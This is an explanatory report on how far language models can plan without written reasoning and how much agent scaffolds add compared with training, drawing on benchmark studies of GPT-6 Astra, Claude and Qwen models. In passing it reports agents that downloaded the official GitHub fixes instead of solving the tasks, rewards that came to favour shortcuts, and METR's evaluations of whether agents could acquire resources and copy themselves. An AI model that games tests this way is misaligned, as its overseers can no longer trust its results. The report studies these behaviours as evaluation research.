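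The trained models' accuracy dropped suddenly as the puzzles got longer. GPT-4o was almost always right on most of the five-step puzzles but no better than guessing on those with six steps. The small network learned three-step puzzles with 8 layers but still failed at four steps with 32, so a shortage of layers alone can't explain the failure.

Xu and colleagues conclude that discovering the method is harder for language models than carrying it out. When they trained models directly on puzzles with six, seven or eight steps, the models never did better than guessing. But models trained only on five-step puzzles could solve some puzzles with up to eight steps. They had learned to trace the path back from the target, and could repeat the same operation a few more times than in training.

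This makes sense because training rewarded only the final answer. On a six-step puzzle, a model that traces five steps correctly and then stops gets no more reward than one that guesses. Xu and colleagues cite an earlier study in which small networks trained on a mixture of short and long problems learned to look at least 15 steps ahead in one forward pass. They also taught their own small network to write out the steps, then gradually removed the writing. It then solved two-path puzzles with six steps, twice as many steps as it had learned to handle on its own.

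So the ceiling depends on how developers train their models, and different training could raise it. Execution has limits too. When models failed on puzzles longer than those they had trained on, they often named a later point on the right path instead of the first one, as if they had stopped partway back to the start. For the 7-billion-parameter Qwen2.5, 95% of errors were of this kind.

When models could write out their steps, they learned to solve 20-step puzzles, the longest Xu and colleagues tried, after only 20 training updates. This is better evidence for the value of writing than a comparison between different tasks, because the puzzle is the same with and without writing.

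GPT-4o received only 100 training examples in this experiment because training it through OpenAI's service is expensive, and more might have helped. The puzzle also tests only a narrow part of planning. The model has to follow a chain of connections, but it never has to compare outcomes or deal with an action that might fail.

### GPT-6 Astra without written reasoning

Another way to measure unwritten reasoning is by how long tasks take people, as with the 50% time horizon, but the model must answer immediately. Ryan Greenblatt, one of Sheffield's co-authors, published such an estimate in December 2025. *Think Fast*, a June 2026 paper, extended the approach to many kinds of task, and in September the same researchers tested Astra on 37 of the paper's benchmarks. They told Astra to begin its reply with the answer and not to plan or check anything, and it used no hidden reasoning tokens.

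*Estimating GPT-6 Astra's no-CoT Time Horizon* puts Astra's time horizon without chain of thought (CoT) at probably 15 to 40 minutes, within a wider range of 8 minutes to an hour. The estimate for GPT-5.5 was 3 minutes, with a very wide margin of error. In *Think Fast*, the researchers had predicted that the horizon could pass 7 minutes by 2028 and reach 30 minutes by the end of the decade. If their new estimate is right, Astra is years ahead of that prediction.

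But the estimate rests partly on invented data. Astra got at least 98% right on ten of the benchmarks, and the set had too few long tasks that it might fail. A straightforward fit to the short-answer tasks gave a horizon of 2.5 hours, which the researchers did not consider informative. They therefore added ten imaginary benchmarks, with tasks that would take a person between 2 and 96 hours, and assumed Astra would fail every task. This brought the horizon down to about 19 minutes. Leaving out the benchmarks Astra had mastered gave about 9 minutes.

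One reader asked what justified the assumption that Astra would fail. The researchers replied that Astra already did badly on some much shorter puzzles, and that no curve is informative when a model solves nearly everything. The assumption seems reasonable, since it is hard to believe that any current model could do 96 hours of human work in one forward pass. The result still depends on how many imaginary benchmarks they add and how long the tasks are. In their checks, the middle estimate ranged from 13 minutes to 1.6 hours.

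The scores on individual benchmarks don't depend on the imaginary ones. Astra did at least as well as GPT-5.5 on 33 of the 37, and gained 19.5 percentage points on average.

| Task | GPT-5.5 correct | Astra correct | Astra's 50% time horizon |
|---|---|---|---|
| Competition mathematics | 39% | 77% | 24 minutes |
| Sudoku | 25% | 31% | 1.5 minutes |
| Chess puzzles | 34% | 78% | 1.2 minutes |
| Tower of London | 37% | 70% | 17 seconds |
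| Chained look-ups | 63% | 100% | Too easy to measure |

The horizons in the last column vary so much that their average is a poor guide to planning. The Tower of London, a standard psychological test in which people work out how to rearrange coloured balls on pegs, is the task here closest to ordinary planning. Astra's horizon on it is 17 seconds, compared with 24 minutes for mathematics. This may be partly because people spend much of their time on a mathematics problem trying to remember a useful fact or doing routine algebra. A network can recall facts almost at once, so a question that takes a person 24 minutes need not involve 24 minutes of consecutive steps.

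The researchers also put a meaningless count from 1 to 500 after the question, which raised Astra's score in competition mathematics by about 12 points. The extra tokens let the network do more calculations in parallel, but they hardly lengthen the longest chain of steps. So on some of these problems, Astra was apparently limited by how much it could calculate in parallel as well as by how many steps it could do in sequence.

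Chained look-ups are more like the path-finding puzzle, since each answer is needed to find the next, and Astra handled chains of up to ten look-ups without an error. Rohan Subramani also found that Astra was much better than OpenAI's earlier GPT-5.6 Sol at questions that require several linked facts. Xu and colleagues thought their ceiling was unlikely to disappear suddenly in the strongest models. Astra's perfect score makes that expectation less certain, although the look-up task is different from theirs.

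Astra's architecture may be part of the reason. Fortune (2026), following a report in The Information, wrote that Astra uses "recurrent depth", meaning it runs the text through some of its layers more than once before producing a token. This increases the number of consecutive steps without adding parameters. According to Sebastian Raschka, who writes about how language models work, a model that does more computation before each token may need to write less, though reusing layers does not in itself suppress written reasoning.

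The increase in depth seems to be modest. *How concerned should we be about Astra's recurrent architecture?* quotes Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, as saying that the depth of Astra's computation is "within a factor of two of GPT-4". Sheffield and colleagues think Astra could still be two or three times as deep as the OpenAI models just before it, since those may have been shallower than GPT-4. OpenAI has not published the architecture, so outsiders can't tell how much of the improvement comes from depth and how much from training. The path-finding results suggest that better training alone could account for some of the improvement.

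### Compared with models that write and use tools

Models get much further when they can write, use tools and see the results. METR's first study of time horizons, in March 2025, found that the 50% horizon had doubled about every seven months, from 2 seconds for GPT-2 to about 50 minutes for Claude 3.7 Sonnet. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* gives about 2 hours and 17 minutes for GPT-5. When METR added an early version of Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview in May 2026, it warned that its tasks can't reliably measure horizons above 16 hours.

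GPT-5.5's estimated horizon without written reasoning was 3 minutes, about 1/45 of the horizon that the earlier GPT-5 had with writing and tools. Astra's 15 to 40 minutes is 1/64 to 1/24 of 16 hours. These ratios compare different models because METR has not published a horizon for GPT-5.5 or Astra.

They also measure different kinds of work. METR's tasks are mostly in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity, and an agent may run a program, read the error message and fix the fault. The immediate-answer tasks are mostly questions with one-token answers. An agent couldn't complete a typical METR task just by thinking before the first token, because it needs information that it can get only by trying something. METR expects horizons across all economically valuable tasks to differ by several orders of magnitude, so the choice of tasks alone could produce a ratio of 45.

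The ratios therefore don't measure how much writing adds to a model's ability, but they do suggest that current models can't do most of the work in METR's longer tasks within a single forward pass. Even the top of Astra's range, an hour, is far less than 16 hours, and many of the tasks behind the one-hour figure are easier for a network than for a person.

An agent on a long task runs a new forward pass for every token, so it can do a little unwritten reasoning thousands of times. But results from the top layers can get back to the bottom layers only through the tokens it writes. If the agent plans a day's work in many consecutive steps, it has to put at least some of the intermediate results into the text, though a reader might not recognise them.

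## How much does a scaffold still add to a current model?

For writing and repairing software, an elaborate scaffold now adds little to a strong model's success rate. In the most careful comparison so far, which used seven models, switching scaffolds changed the outcome of about as many tasks as rerunning the same one. Scaffolds still greatly affect cost, and on some other tasks they greatly affect success too. On a benchmark of unfamiliar games, GPT-6 Astra scored 62.7% with one scaffold and 99.9% with another.

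### Holding the model fixed

Researchers measure what a scaffold adds by running one model on the same tasks in two scaffolds, then comparing how many tasks it completes and what the runs cost. If the two agents used different models, a difference in their behaviour could come from the model or the scaffold, as Rombaut points out in *Inside the Scaffold* (2026).

Public leaderboards often ignore this. *“LLM Agent Performance” Is Not a Single Evaluation Target* (Zhu, Sun and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of two models that score 62 and 58. If both ran in the same scaffold, the gap is evidence about the models, at least in that scaffold. If each ran in a scaffold tuned for it, the comparison is between two complete agents, and the lower-scoring agent may contain the better model.

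Chance also affects scores, because a model rarely does exactly the same thing twice. On a set of 50 tasks, each task is worth 2 percentage points. *What Does a Harness Buy?* (Liu and Han, 2026) cites a study in which ten identical runs of one agent differed by up to 6 points. A scaffold that seems to add 3 points in a single run may therefore add nothing.

### From a large gap to almost none

In December 2025, the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests AI models, published evidence of a large gap between a minimal scaffold and the best ones. Its *Frontier AI Trends Report* charts results on SWE-bench, a benchmark in which agents fix problems in real software projects. The chart compares the strongest model at each date in a minimal ReAct loop with the strongest model in the best scaffold that outside developers had built by then.

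The gap was widest in late 2024, when the better scaffold gave "an almost 40% increase in average success rate". This could mean percentage points or a relative increase. Either way, the better scaffold helped more than a newer model did, since even the newest models in a minimal scaffold had not matched the best agents of the previous generation. *Scaffold Effects on GAIA* (Starace, 2026) cites a similar difference for a single model from that period. Claude 3.5 Sonnet solved 33% of SWE-bench Verified, a checked subset of SWE-bench, when researchers made little effort to get the best out of it, and 62.2% when they made a lot.

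AISI sees signs that the two lines on the chart have since converged, but it can't tell why. Models may need scaffolds less, the best agents may be so close to the maximum score that others can catch up, or developers may not yet have adapted their scaffolds to the newest models. The chart also uses the best of many scaffolds at each date, and some of those may lead partly because developers tuned them on SWE-bench itself.

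METR ran a more direct test in February 2026. METR measures most time horizons with its own scaffolds, ReAct and Triframe, and critics suspected that these understated the models' abilities. Anthropic's Claude Code and OpenAI's Codex, both commercial coding agents, had received far more engineering work than METR's scaffolds, each for its developer's own models. METR therefore measured Claude Opus 4.5 in Claude Code and GPT-5 in Codex, and compared the results with its earlier measurements of Opus 4.5 in ReAct and GPT-5 in Triframe.

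METR resampled its results many times to see how easily chance could change the ranking. Claude Code beat ReAct in 50.7% of the samples, so neither was clearly better. Codex beat Triframe in only 14.5%, so Triframe may have been slightly better, but the difference was not statistically significant. Less thorough tests with earlier models, starting with Claude 3.7 Sonnet in April 2025, had not shown major improvements either.

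The test may have been somewhat unfair to the commercial products. People usually check in on Claude Code and Codex while they work, but nobody did so in METR's tasks. GPT-5 in Codex ended many runs by offering to do more "if you want", but there was no user to answer. METR thinks better prompts could have helped moderately. It also didn't test GPT-5-Codex, a version of the model that might use Codex better, though it doubts that version would have more than doubled the time horizon. The results make a very large advantage for the commercial scaffolds unlikely, but the test could have missed a moderate one.

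### Switching scaffolds or running the same one again

To separate the effect of a scaffold from chance, Liu and Han ran seven models in three scaffolds on SWE-bench Verified, then repeated many of the runs unchanged.

The smallest scaffold, mini-SWE-agent, gives the model one tool, a command line, and stops when the conversation grows too long for the model. Claude Code and OpenCode have separate tools for searching and editing files, and they shorten the conversation automatically. Claude Code sends about 16,600 tokens of instructions and tool descriptions with every request, roughly 20 times as many as mini-SWE-agent.

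The table gives results for five of the models on the 45 hardest tasks. If a cell has several numbers, each comes from a separate run.

| Model | Claude Code | mini-SWE-agent | OpenCode |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 36, 37, 36 | 37 | 38 |
| HY4-Preview | 23, 24 | 26, 24 | 21, 24 |
| DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash | 24, 23 | 21, 20 | 27, 27 |
| GLM-5.3-Flash | 22, 19 | 20, 18 | 18, 18 |
| Qwen3.6-35B-A3B | 11, 10 | 15, 13 | 11, 11 |

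No scaffold is best for every model. Across all seven models, switching scaffolds changed the outcome between pass and fail on a median of 13% of these tasks. Repeating a run also changed the outcome on 13%, while switching models changed it on 26%. Agents with the same model mostly edited the same files whichever scaffold they used.

With only 45 tasks, even a real difference of 13 points would be statistically significant only about half the time. Liu and Han therefore ran four of the models on another 445 tasks, where most differences between two scaffolds on the same model were within 5 points. Averaged over the four models, Claude Code and mini-SWE-agent differed by 0.2 points. Opus 5.5 solved 93% to 95% of these easier tasks with every scaffold, so a scaffold had little room to improve its score.

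Liu and Han also ran Claude Opus 5 in Claude Code without the file-editing tools, then without the command line, and then in a release of Claude Code from a year earlier. Each time, the number of hard tasks it solved differed from the usual result by at most one. At least on these tasks, Opus 5 could evidently work around a missing tool.

Other studies have found much larger effects. They differ in the baseline, in whether the scaffold adds planning or only tools and memory, in whether they measure success or cost, and in how well the scaffold suits the model.

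### The baseline

A scaffold can look impressive because it is compared with a poor alternative. In *Just a Wrapper?* (2026), Gundlach, Brown and colleagues analysed data on 18 models from the Holistic Agent Leaderboard (HAL), which records accuracy and cost on tasks such as web research, programming and reproducing scientific results. HAL usually runs each model in both a scaffold made for the benchmark and a general one, the HAL generalist, in which the model takes every action by writing Python code.

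Most of the specialist scaffolds improved accuracy on average, though some did so only by using many more tokens. The effects varied by task and model. On a benchmark of scientific data analysis, a scaffold that has the model debug its own code made models more accurate and cheaper to run. On GAIA, which tests general assistants with questions that require searching the web and reading files, switching to the specialist scaffold helped some models and harmed others.

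All these effects are relative to the HAL generalist. Gundlach and colleagues note that many of the scaffolds would have looked far better against a baseline with no tools. They also warn that a specialist scaffold may be so closely tailored to its benchmark that it works less well elsewhere.

They also report that scaffolds explain more of the variation in their data than models do, after accounting for the benchmark and the price of a run. But better models usually cost more, so accounting for price probably removes part of the difference between models. Their result is about performance at a given price, so it doesn't imply that choosing a scaffold matters more than choosing a model.

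*AgentSynth* (Xie, Xu and colleagues, 2025) used the lowest baseline of these studies. Models operated a desktop computer by looking at screenshots and writing code to move the mouse and press keys, first with no further help and then with a scaffold called Agent S3, which plans the task and checks intermediate steps. On the easiest tasks, the scaffold roughly doubled the success rates of the weaker models, o4-mini and GPT-4.1. With the scaffold, GPT-5.1 did better still, but its success rate fell from 62% on the easiest tasks to 14% on the hardest, which were longer.

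Sometimes a baseline scores low because the scaffold is poorly connected to the benchmark. Liu and Han describe a study in which one scaffold scored 19.1% with a minimal adapter to the benchmark and 73.4% with a full one. This 54.3-point difference, which has nothing to do with planning, is larger than any gap between scaffolds in the other studies here.

### Planning, tools and memory

Most of the coding scaffolds give the model tools and manage its conversation, but leave the planning to the model. La Malfa and colleagues tested a scaffold that takes over much of the planning. As in LLM+P, the model writes a formal description of the problem and a classical planner searches for the plan, but this scaffold also makes further calls to the model to repair the description. The table shows the percentage of problems solved in four formal planning domains, with and without the scaffold.

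| Domain | GPT-5.4 alone | GPT-5.4 with scaffold | Gemini 3 Flash alone | Gemini 3 Flash with scaffold |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Depots | 21.3 | 90.0 | 99.2 | 99.0 |
| Logistics | 49.3 | 100 | 96.8 | 97.5 |
| Disguised Blocksworld | 33.3 | 100 | 97.0 | 97.3 |
| Disguised logistics | 7.3 | 100 | 97.5 | 97.3 |

The same scaffold greatly improved GPT-5.4's results but did not help Gemini 3 Flash, which could already solve almost every task. GPT-5.4's low scores without the scaffold suggest that it ran with little or no written reasoning. If so, the classical planner may have done planning that GPT-5.4 could have done itself with a different setting.

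A planning scaffold can also make a model perform worse. On hard Sokoban puzzles with very long corridors, it raised GPT-5's success rate from 34% to 40% but lowered Gemini 3 Flash's from 76% to 68% and Gemini 2.5 Flash's from 78% to 20%. Faulty puzzle descriptions are a likely reason for the drops, since the planner relies on them.

Starace found that the choice of scaffold can have a large effect on GAIA scores, even without a classical planner. He ran five models in three scaffolds: a ReAct loop, a scaffold that writes a full plan before acting, and one with separate calls for planning, acting and rating. On the harder of two levels, Claude Opus 4.7 got 56% right with ReAct and 84% with the three-part scaffold. GPT-5.5's best and worst scaffolds differed by only about 6 points.

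Before collecting data, Starace predicted that stronger models would depend less on the scaffold. The Claude models matched this prediction at the easier level, but at the harder level Opus, the strongest of them, gained the most from the scaffold. This is the best evidence here against the idea that scaffolds stop mattering as models improve.

Three things limit how much this result shows. Starace had switched off the models' extended reasoning to save money, so the planning scaffolds may have done work that the models normally do for themselves. The ReAct agent also had to operate a web browser, while the other two scaffolds had a search tool and a text editor. Finally, the 28-point gap excludes runs that failed because of a software fault between the test program and Anthropic's service. Counting those runs as wrong answers reduces the gap to 14 points.

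Liu and Han found weak evidence of the same trade-off between reasoning and scaffolding. When they switched off reasoning in a small Qwen model, its score on the hard coding tasks fell by 11 points in mini-SWE-agent but rose slightly in Claude Code and OpenCode. Eleven points is only five tasks, so this could be chance. But it fits the other results, in which a scaffold helps most when the model writes out little reasoning.

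A scaffold can also have a large effect through memory alone. ARC-AGI-3 is a benchmark of small interactive games without instructions, so the player must work out the rules and the goal by trying things. In September 2026 the ARC Prize Foundation, which runs the benchmark, published *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* with two scores from the same day. Astra scored 62.7% in the foundation's Standard harness, which is the same for every company's models, and 99.9% in a harness that uses features OpenAI designed to manage the model's context, the text it can see at each step.

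The 37-point difference is larger than the one Starace found, although neither harness is known to do the planning. An agent that learns a game's rules by experiment needs to remember what it has tried, or it will repeat old mistakes as AutoGPT did. The foundation uses the 62.7% score to compare Astra with other companies' models, but the 99.9% score is the better guide to what Astra can do with support made for it.

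### Success and cost

Two scaffolds that complete the same tasks can use very different numbers of tokens. In *The Scaffold Effect in Coding Agents*, a workshop paper at the machine learning conference ICML, Vats and Golev (2026) tested two models in three open-source scaffolds. They ran each combination once on 50 command-line tasks, such as fixing bugs, building software and recovering data. To compare token use, they divided all the tokens an agent had used, including those on failed tasks, by the number of tasks it had solved.

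| Scaffold | Solved, Qwen 3.6 Plus | Solved, MiniMax M2.5 | Tokens per solved task, Qwen | Tokens per solved task, MiniMax |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Goose | 48% | 38% | 28,000 | 37,000 |
| OpenHands-SDK | 50% | 46% | 841,000 | 843,000 |
| OpenCode | 50% | 46% | 1,148,000 | 1,547,000 |

The scaffolds' success rates differed by at most 8 points, but their token use differed by a factor of about 40. With only 50 tasks, most of the differences in success could easily be due to chance. Vats and Golev gave all three scaffolds nearly the same system prompt, so the study can't show what a better prompt might add. Their separate count of failures lists slightly fewer solved tasks than the table implies, for example 17 instead of 19 for Goose with MiniMax, but this hardly affects the token comparison.

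A bigger problem with the 40-fold figure is that Goose's counter may leave out some of the text that the others include. Goose with Qwen took about 18 turns per task, so its total works out at about 750 tokens per turn, compared with about 26,000 for OpenCode. That seems too few, because an agent normally has to resend its instructions and the conversation so far on every turn. Vats and Golev mention differences in token accounting as a possible cause, though they consider the ratio sound. The gap between OpenCode and OpenHands-SDK is less than twofold.

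The scaffolds also failed in different ways with both models. Goose tended to stop when stuck. OpenHands-SDK more often submitted a wrong solution or used up its turns, and OpenCode more often ran out of time. People who check the work may care more about this than about a few points in success rate, because a wrong solution that looks finished takes longer to deal with than a reported failure.

Liu and Han measured cost in money, at each company's list prices, and found smaller gaps. On the hard tasks, the gap per task between the most expensive scaffold and the cheapest was 8% with Claude Opus 5.5 and three- to fourfold with GLM-5.3-Flash. With GLM, a solved task cost 4.28 yuan in Claude Code and 1.36 yuan in OpenCode.

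The number of tokens a scaffold uses depends on the length of its fixed instructions, how much of the conversation it keeps, and how many steps the model takes. With DeepSeek-V4-Flash, mini-SWE-agent used the most tokens despite being the smallest scaffold, because it needed 141 steps to Claude Code's 104 and each step resends a growing conversation.

Gundlach and colleagues found the largest cost effect. In some cases, a specialist scaffold could match the HAL generalist's accuracy at about one hundredth of the cost. They estimate that the price of running a model at a given level of performance falls about tenfold a year, so this saving would equal about two years of progress. This is the extreme case, though, and it again depends on the baseline.

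Scaffolds therefore look much more important if we measure cost rather than success. Cost matters to anyone paying for an agent, but it is weak evidence of whether the model can plan without help.

### How well model and scaffold fit

The same scaffold can be the best choice for one model and the worst for another. In Liu and Han's tests on the 445 easier tasks, OpenCode scored 8 to 9 points lower than the other scaffolds with Qwen3.8-27B. With DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash on the hard tasks, it scored 14 points higher than mini-SWE-agent in two separate runs. But on the easier tasks with DeepSeek, the two scaffolds were less than 2 points apart.

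OpenCode's trouble with Qwen probably came from how it handled replies that reached the length limit. Each scaffold limits how long a single reply can be. When Qwen reached the limit, Claude Code prompted it to continue. OpenCode did not, so 34 of its attempts ended at the limit, and 33 of them failed. With a higher limit, OpenCode succeeded in 99 of 146 attempts on the affected tasks, up from 86, though chance alone would produce a change that large about 8% of the time.

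A poor fit between model and scaffold can change which model looks best. On GAIA, Gundlach and colleagues found that two models had only a 58% chance of ranking in the same order under both scaffolds, compared with 50% if the rankings were unrelated. On CORE-Bench, which tests whether agents can reproduce published research, the models that did best in one scaffold tended to do worse than others in Claude Code. METR found preliminary signs of a similar pattern, with Opus 4.5 doing better in ReAct and GPT-5 in Triframe.

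Claude models did exceptionally well in Claude Code on CORE-Bench. Gundlach and colleagues suggest that Anthropic may gain from developing the models and the scaffold together, including by training Claude inside Claude Code, though their data can't confirm this. But in the newer coding tests, Opus 5.5 did no better in Claude Code than elsewhere on the hard tasks, and only about 2 points better on the easier ones.

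### Token budgets

A scaffold can also appear to fail because the agent ran out of tokens. METR first gave Opus 4.5 a budget of 8 million tokens per task and GPT-5 16 million. In Claude Code, Opus's score was still rising as it neared the limit, so METR ran it again with 32 million, but the time horizon barely changed. A larger budget doesn't help much if the agent has already settled on a bad solution or thinks it has finished.

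The amount of text a model can see at once is a separate limit, and the scaffold has more influence here. With Qwen3.8-27B, 11 of mini-SWE-agent's 45 attempts at the hard tasks ended because the conversation no longer fitted, while the scaffolds that shorten the conversation lost at most one attempt this way. Most of those 11 attempts were at tasks the other scaffolds also failed, so more room would have saved few of them. The scaffold matters more when space is very tight. Liu and Han cite a study in which better handling of the conversation nearly doubled a small model's score within a limit of 20,000 tokens.

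### Why a score is a lower bound

A score from one scaffold is a lower bound on what a model can do, because the model might complete some of the tasks it failed if it had a different scaffold. The upper limit is the model's score with the best scaffold anyone could build for it, and nobody knows how to find that scaffold. Astra's 62.7% on ARC-AGI-3 was a correct measurement, but it was 37 points below what the model could do.

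*Evaluating Language-Model Agents on Realistic Autonomous Tasks*, a 2023 paper by METR (then called ARC Evals), describes four simple agents that METR built around the language models of the time. METR tested them on 12 tasks relevant to whether an AI system could acquire resources, copy itself and adapt to obstacles. The agents completed only the easiest tasks. But METR expected that further training of the same models could produce much more capable agents, and it did not think its results could rule out dangerous abilities in the near future.

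Evaluation results may understate what a model can do with a better scaffold. According to Starace, METR's main paper on time horizons treats its figures as reasonable lower bounds, and METR spent two to three weeks of engineering time tuning scaffolds for two of the models but less on the rest. AISI says it may underestimate what models can do because it doesn't always build special scaffolds or use as much computing power as it could. Someone with a strong motive, such as a criminal group or the model's own developer, might put in more effort than METR or AISI did.

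The lower bound holds only if the successes are real. A lucky run can put a score above what the agent would achieve on average. An agent can also look up the answer instead of working it out. In early runs with web access, Liu and Han found that the DeepSeek and Qwen models downloaded the official fix from GitHub in 71% of attempts. The researchers discarded those runs and blocked the agents' internet access.

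A score achieved with a scaffold doesn't always measure the model's own planning ability. When a scaffold supplies tools or memory, the model still has to choose the actions, so success is evidence that it can plan. But GPT-5.4 scored 100% on logistics problems when combined with a classical planner, and that score is a lower bound only for the combination. The lower bound for its unaided planning is the 49% it scored alone.

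## Can training replace the scaffold?

Training can replace much of the planning that scaffolds used to do, at least for tasks where a program can check the result. Models now learn to split up a task, notice a mistake and try something else, which developers in 2023 had to request in prompts or enforce with loops. The Chinese company Moonshot has also trained a model to decide when to hand parts of a task to other agents. But training cannot give a model a search engine, a password or a place to keep files, so some code will always be needed to provide them.

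### Learning from whole tasks

When a language model trains on text written by people, it sees the correct next token even after a wrong guess, so it gets little practice at continuing from its own mistakes, which aren't corrected this way when it acts as an agent. Published text also rarely shows a writer making an error, noticing it and starting again, because most writers fix their errors before publishing. A model that imitates such text will tend to treat its own error as a fact and build on it.

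Reinforcement learning on whole tasks gives the model this missing practice. A common version works like this.

1. The model attempts the same task several times, from start to finish.
2. A program checks each result, for instance by running a software project's tests, and gives a reward of 1 for success and 0 for failure.
3. The training code compares each reward with the average. If two of eight attempts succeed, the average is 0.25, so each success counts as +0.75 and each failure as −0.25.
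4. The training code adjusts the network so that the tokens in the successful attempts become more likely and those in the failed attempts less likely.

A successful attempt to fix a bug may include a wrong fix, a failed test, a remark that the fault must be elsewhere, and a second fix that works. Training makes this whole sequence more likely, including the step where the model identifies its error, so the prompt doesn't need to include instructions for self-criticism, as AutoGPT's did.

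The AI researcher Andrej Karpathy (quoted in Willison, 2025) wrote that models trained on checkable tasks learn to break problems into intermediate calculations and to go "back and forth to figure things out". In *The State Of LLMs 2025*, Raschka describes DeepSeek's January 2025 R1 paper as very important because it showed that reinforcement learning can produce this kind of reasoning. Such training is also the most likely reason for the improvement from GPT-4.1 to GPT-5 on formal planning problems.

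The method works only if the model already succeeds now and then, because if all eight attempts fail, every reward equals the average and the model learns nothing. Someone must also be able to define the reward. In April 2025 Willison quoted a comment that this requirement had limited the method to mathematics, logic and code, though it had more recently expanded to factual questions that take several searches to answer. Nobody has a comparable test for a task such as planning a wedding.

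A reward for the final result doesn't show which steps contributed to it. According to VentureBeat's *Former DeepSeeker and collaborators release new method for training reliable AI agents*, a team trained small Qwen models as agents and found that they reasoned well at first, but the rewards came to favour shortcuts and the agents grew repetitive. The team called this the "Echo trap". Training can therefore also produce the kind of repetition that people used to blame on AutoGPT's loop.

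### Trained in one scaffold, tested in another

A model that learns to plan inside one scaffold may learn that scaffold's way of working rather than a general skill. *DCAS* (Thangarajah, Chen and Hassan, 2026) tested this on SWE-bench Verified. The paper's software, also called DCAS (Decoupling CLI Agent Scaffolding), translates messages between a scaffold and a model, which let the researchers run other companies' models inside an unmodified copy of Claude Code.

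They distinguish two senses of planning. In explicit planning, the model writes a plan before it acts, as in Claude Code's plan mode. Implicit planning is the way an agent works from turn to turn: how finely it divides the work, when it stops reading code and starts editing, what order it uses its tools in, and what it does after a failure. These habits are visible in the record of a run, so implicit planning in this sense isn't latent planning. Calling them "planning" stretches the word, since an agent can follow a habit without considering where it leads.

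Most public training data for coding agents comes from one scaffold, OpenHands. Thangarajah and colleagues compared four models that other groups had trained as coding agents with the same models before that training, measuring the percentage of tasks each solved in four scaffolds.

| Model | OpenHands | Claude Code | OpenCode | mini-SWE-agent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-32B, before agent training | 29.0 | 23.2 | 18.4 | 8.0 |
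| SWE-Lego, from Qwen3-32B | 52.6 | 44.2 | 8.4 | 37.6 |
| SERA, from Qwen3-32B | 54.2 | 33.4 | 35.8 | 26.4 |
| Nex-N1, from Qwen3-32B | 50.5 | 50.8 | 26.2 | 15.6 |
| Qwen3-30B, before agent training | 25.2 | 26.8 | 27.6 | 14.0 |
| Nebius, from Qwen3-30B | 49.7 | 46.0 | 35.8 | 20.4 |

SWE-Lego and Nebius were trained on runs in OpenHands, and both scored lower in every other scaffold. The gap between a model's scores in its best and worst scaffolds was 28 to 44 points for the four trained models, compared with 21 and 14 for the two starting models. Thangarajah and colleagues conclude that training causes the gap. They think the models learned OpenHands' way of planning, which conflicted with that of the other scaffolds.

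The table supports a weaker conclusion. A model that scores 29% has less room to fall than one that scores 54%. In relative terms, Qwen3-32B's scores varied more before training than SERA's did afterwards. Qwen3-32B's best score was 3.6 times its worst, while SERA's best was about twice its worst. The trained models' OpenHands scores also come from earlier reports, which may have used different settings. Training in one scaffold usually helped in the others too. Outside OpenHands, the trained models beat their starting models in 11 of 12 comparisons. The exception, SWE-Lego in OpenCode, had little to do with planning, because OpenCode couldn't parse the model's tool-call format.

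### Can a model learn to plan from 576 examples?

Thangarajah and colleagues next measured how much a better plan helps. They ran a 30-billion-parameter Qwen coding model in Claude Code and varied only the plan. The model solved 42.8% of the tasks without a plan, 48.2% with its own plan, and 57.8% with a plan from Claude Sonnet 4.5.

The 15-point gain is large, but it doesn't measure planning alone. The planner could spend up to 500 turns reading the code before writing anything, so Sonnet's plans may have included a diagnosis of the bug. Plans from the more capable Claude Opus 4.5 helped slightly less, with scores of 54.2% and 56.0% in two configurations. Thangarajah and colleagues suggest that Opus may have assumed too much of the smaller model. The difference could also be chance, since it is only 9 to 18 tasks out of 500.

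To build the ability into the Qwen model, they had another model, GLM-4.7, plan and then fix software problems inside Claude Code. They kept the 576 runs in which the fix worked and trained Qwen to imitate them. Qwen never learned from its own attempts, so this was not reinforcement learning. All 576 runs used Claude Code, so the other scaffolds in the next table were new to Qwen.

| Scaffold | Before training, no plan | Before training, own plan | After training, no plan | After training, own plan |
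|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Code, version used in training | 42.8 | 48.2 | 52.8 | 55.8 |
| Claude Code, newer version | Not tested | Not tested | 54.6 | 57.2 |
| OpenCode | 46.0 | 47.4 | 47.6 | 49.4 |
| mini-SWE-agent | 35.4 | 37.2 | 39.2 | 42.4 |

In Claude Code, the trained model with its own plan came within 2 points of the untrained model with Sonnet's plan. The improvement carried over only partly to the other scaffolds. Without a written plan, training raised the score by 10 points in Claude Code, 3.8 in mini-SWE-agent and 1.6 in OpenCode. The OpenCode gain is 8 tasks out of 500 and could be chance. Thangarajah and colleagues report larger gains of 7.0 points in mini-SWE-agent and 3.4 in OpenCode, but they compare the trained model with a plan to the untrained model without one.

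They conclude that the model learned a structural skill and not just the conventions of Claude Code. The small transfer suggests it learned some of both. Training also slightly widened the gap between the best and worst of the three scaffolds, from about 11 points to 14 without a plan. They criticise the same effect in models trained on OpenHands.

Thangarajah and colleagues trained a second version of the model on only the planning half of the runs. It solved 53.8% of the tasks without a written plan and 53.2% when it wrote one first. They take this as evidence that the two senses of planning are separate, because in their view the model absorbed the working habits but never learned to follow a plan. A simpler explanation for the apparent working habits is that Qwen may have become better at finding its way around a project, since the planning half had about 25 turns per task in which GLM-4.7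 could search and read code with Claude Code's tools. The researchers accept that general exposure to successful runs may account for part of the gains. They didn't train a model on only the execution half, or on runs with deliberately bad plans, which would have helped to separate the two explanations.

### Recursion that the model writes

AutoGPT could start further GPT agents, and BabyAGI's code repeatedly split an objective into tasks. *Recursive Language Models* (Zhang, Kraska and Khattab, 2025) lets the model write this kind of recursion itself. Suppose the swimming pool errand covers 3,000 pools, and their web pages contain far more text than the model can read at once.

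1. The code stores all the pages in a variable in a programming environment. It tells the model how long the text is and shows it a short sample.
2. The model writes a program. This might cut the text into 3,000 pages and send each one to another language model with the question "When does this pool open on Sunday?"
3. The code runs the program and stores the answers in another variable. The first model sees only a short extract of anything the program prints.
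4. The model writes more code, for example to sort the answers or ask again about unclear pages, until it marks a variable as the final result.

Here the model decides how to split the task and what to ask about each part. BabyAGI's code called the model in a fixed order, whereas this model can write a loop that makes thousands of calls. But Zhang and colleagues still define the system as a scaffold. Their code supplies the programming environment and the function for calling another model, and limits how deeply calls can be nested. They also chose GPT-5 for the top level and the cheaper GPT-5-mini for the calls below it.

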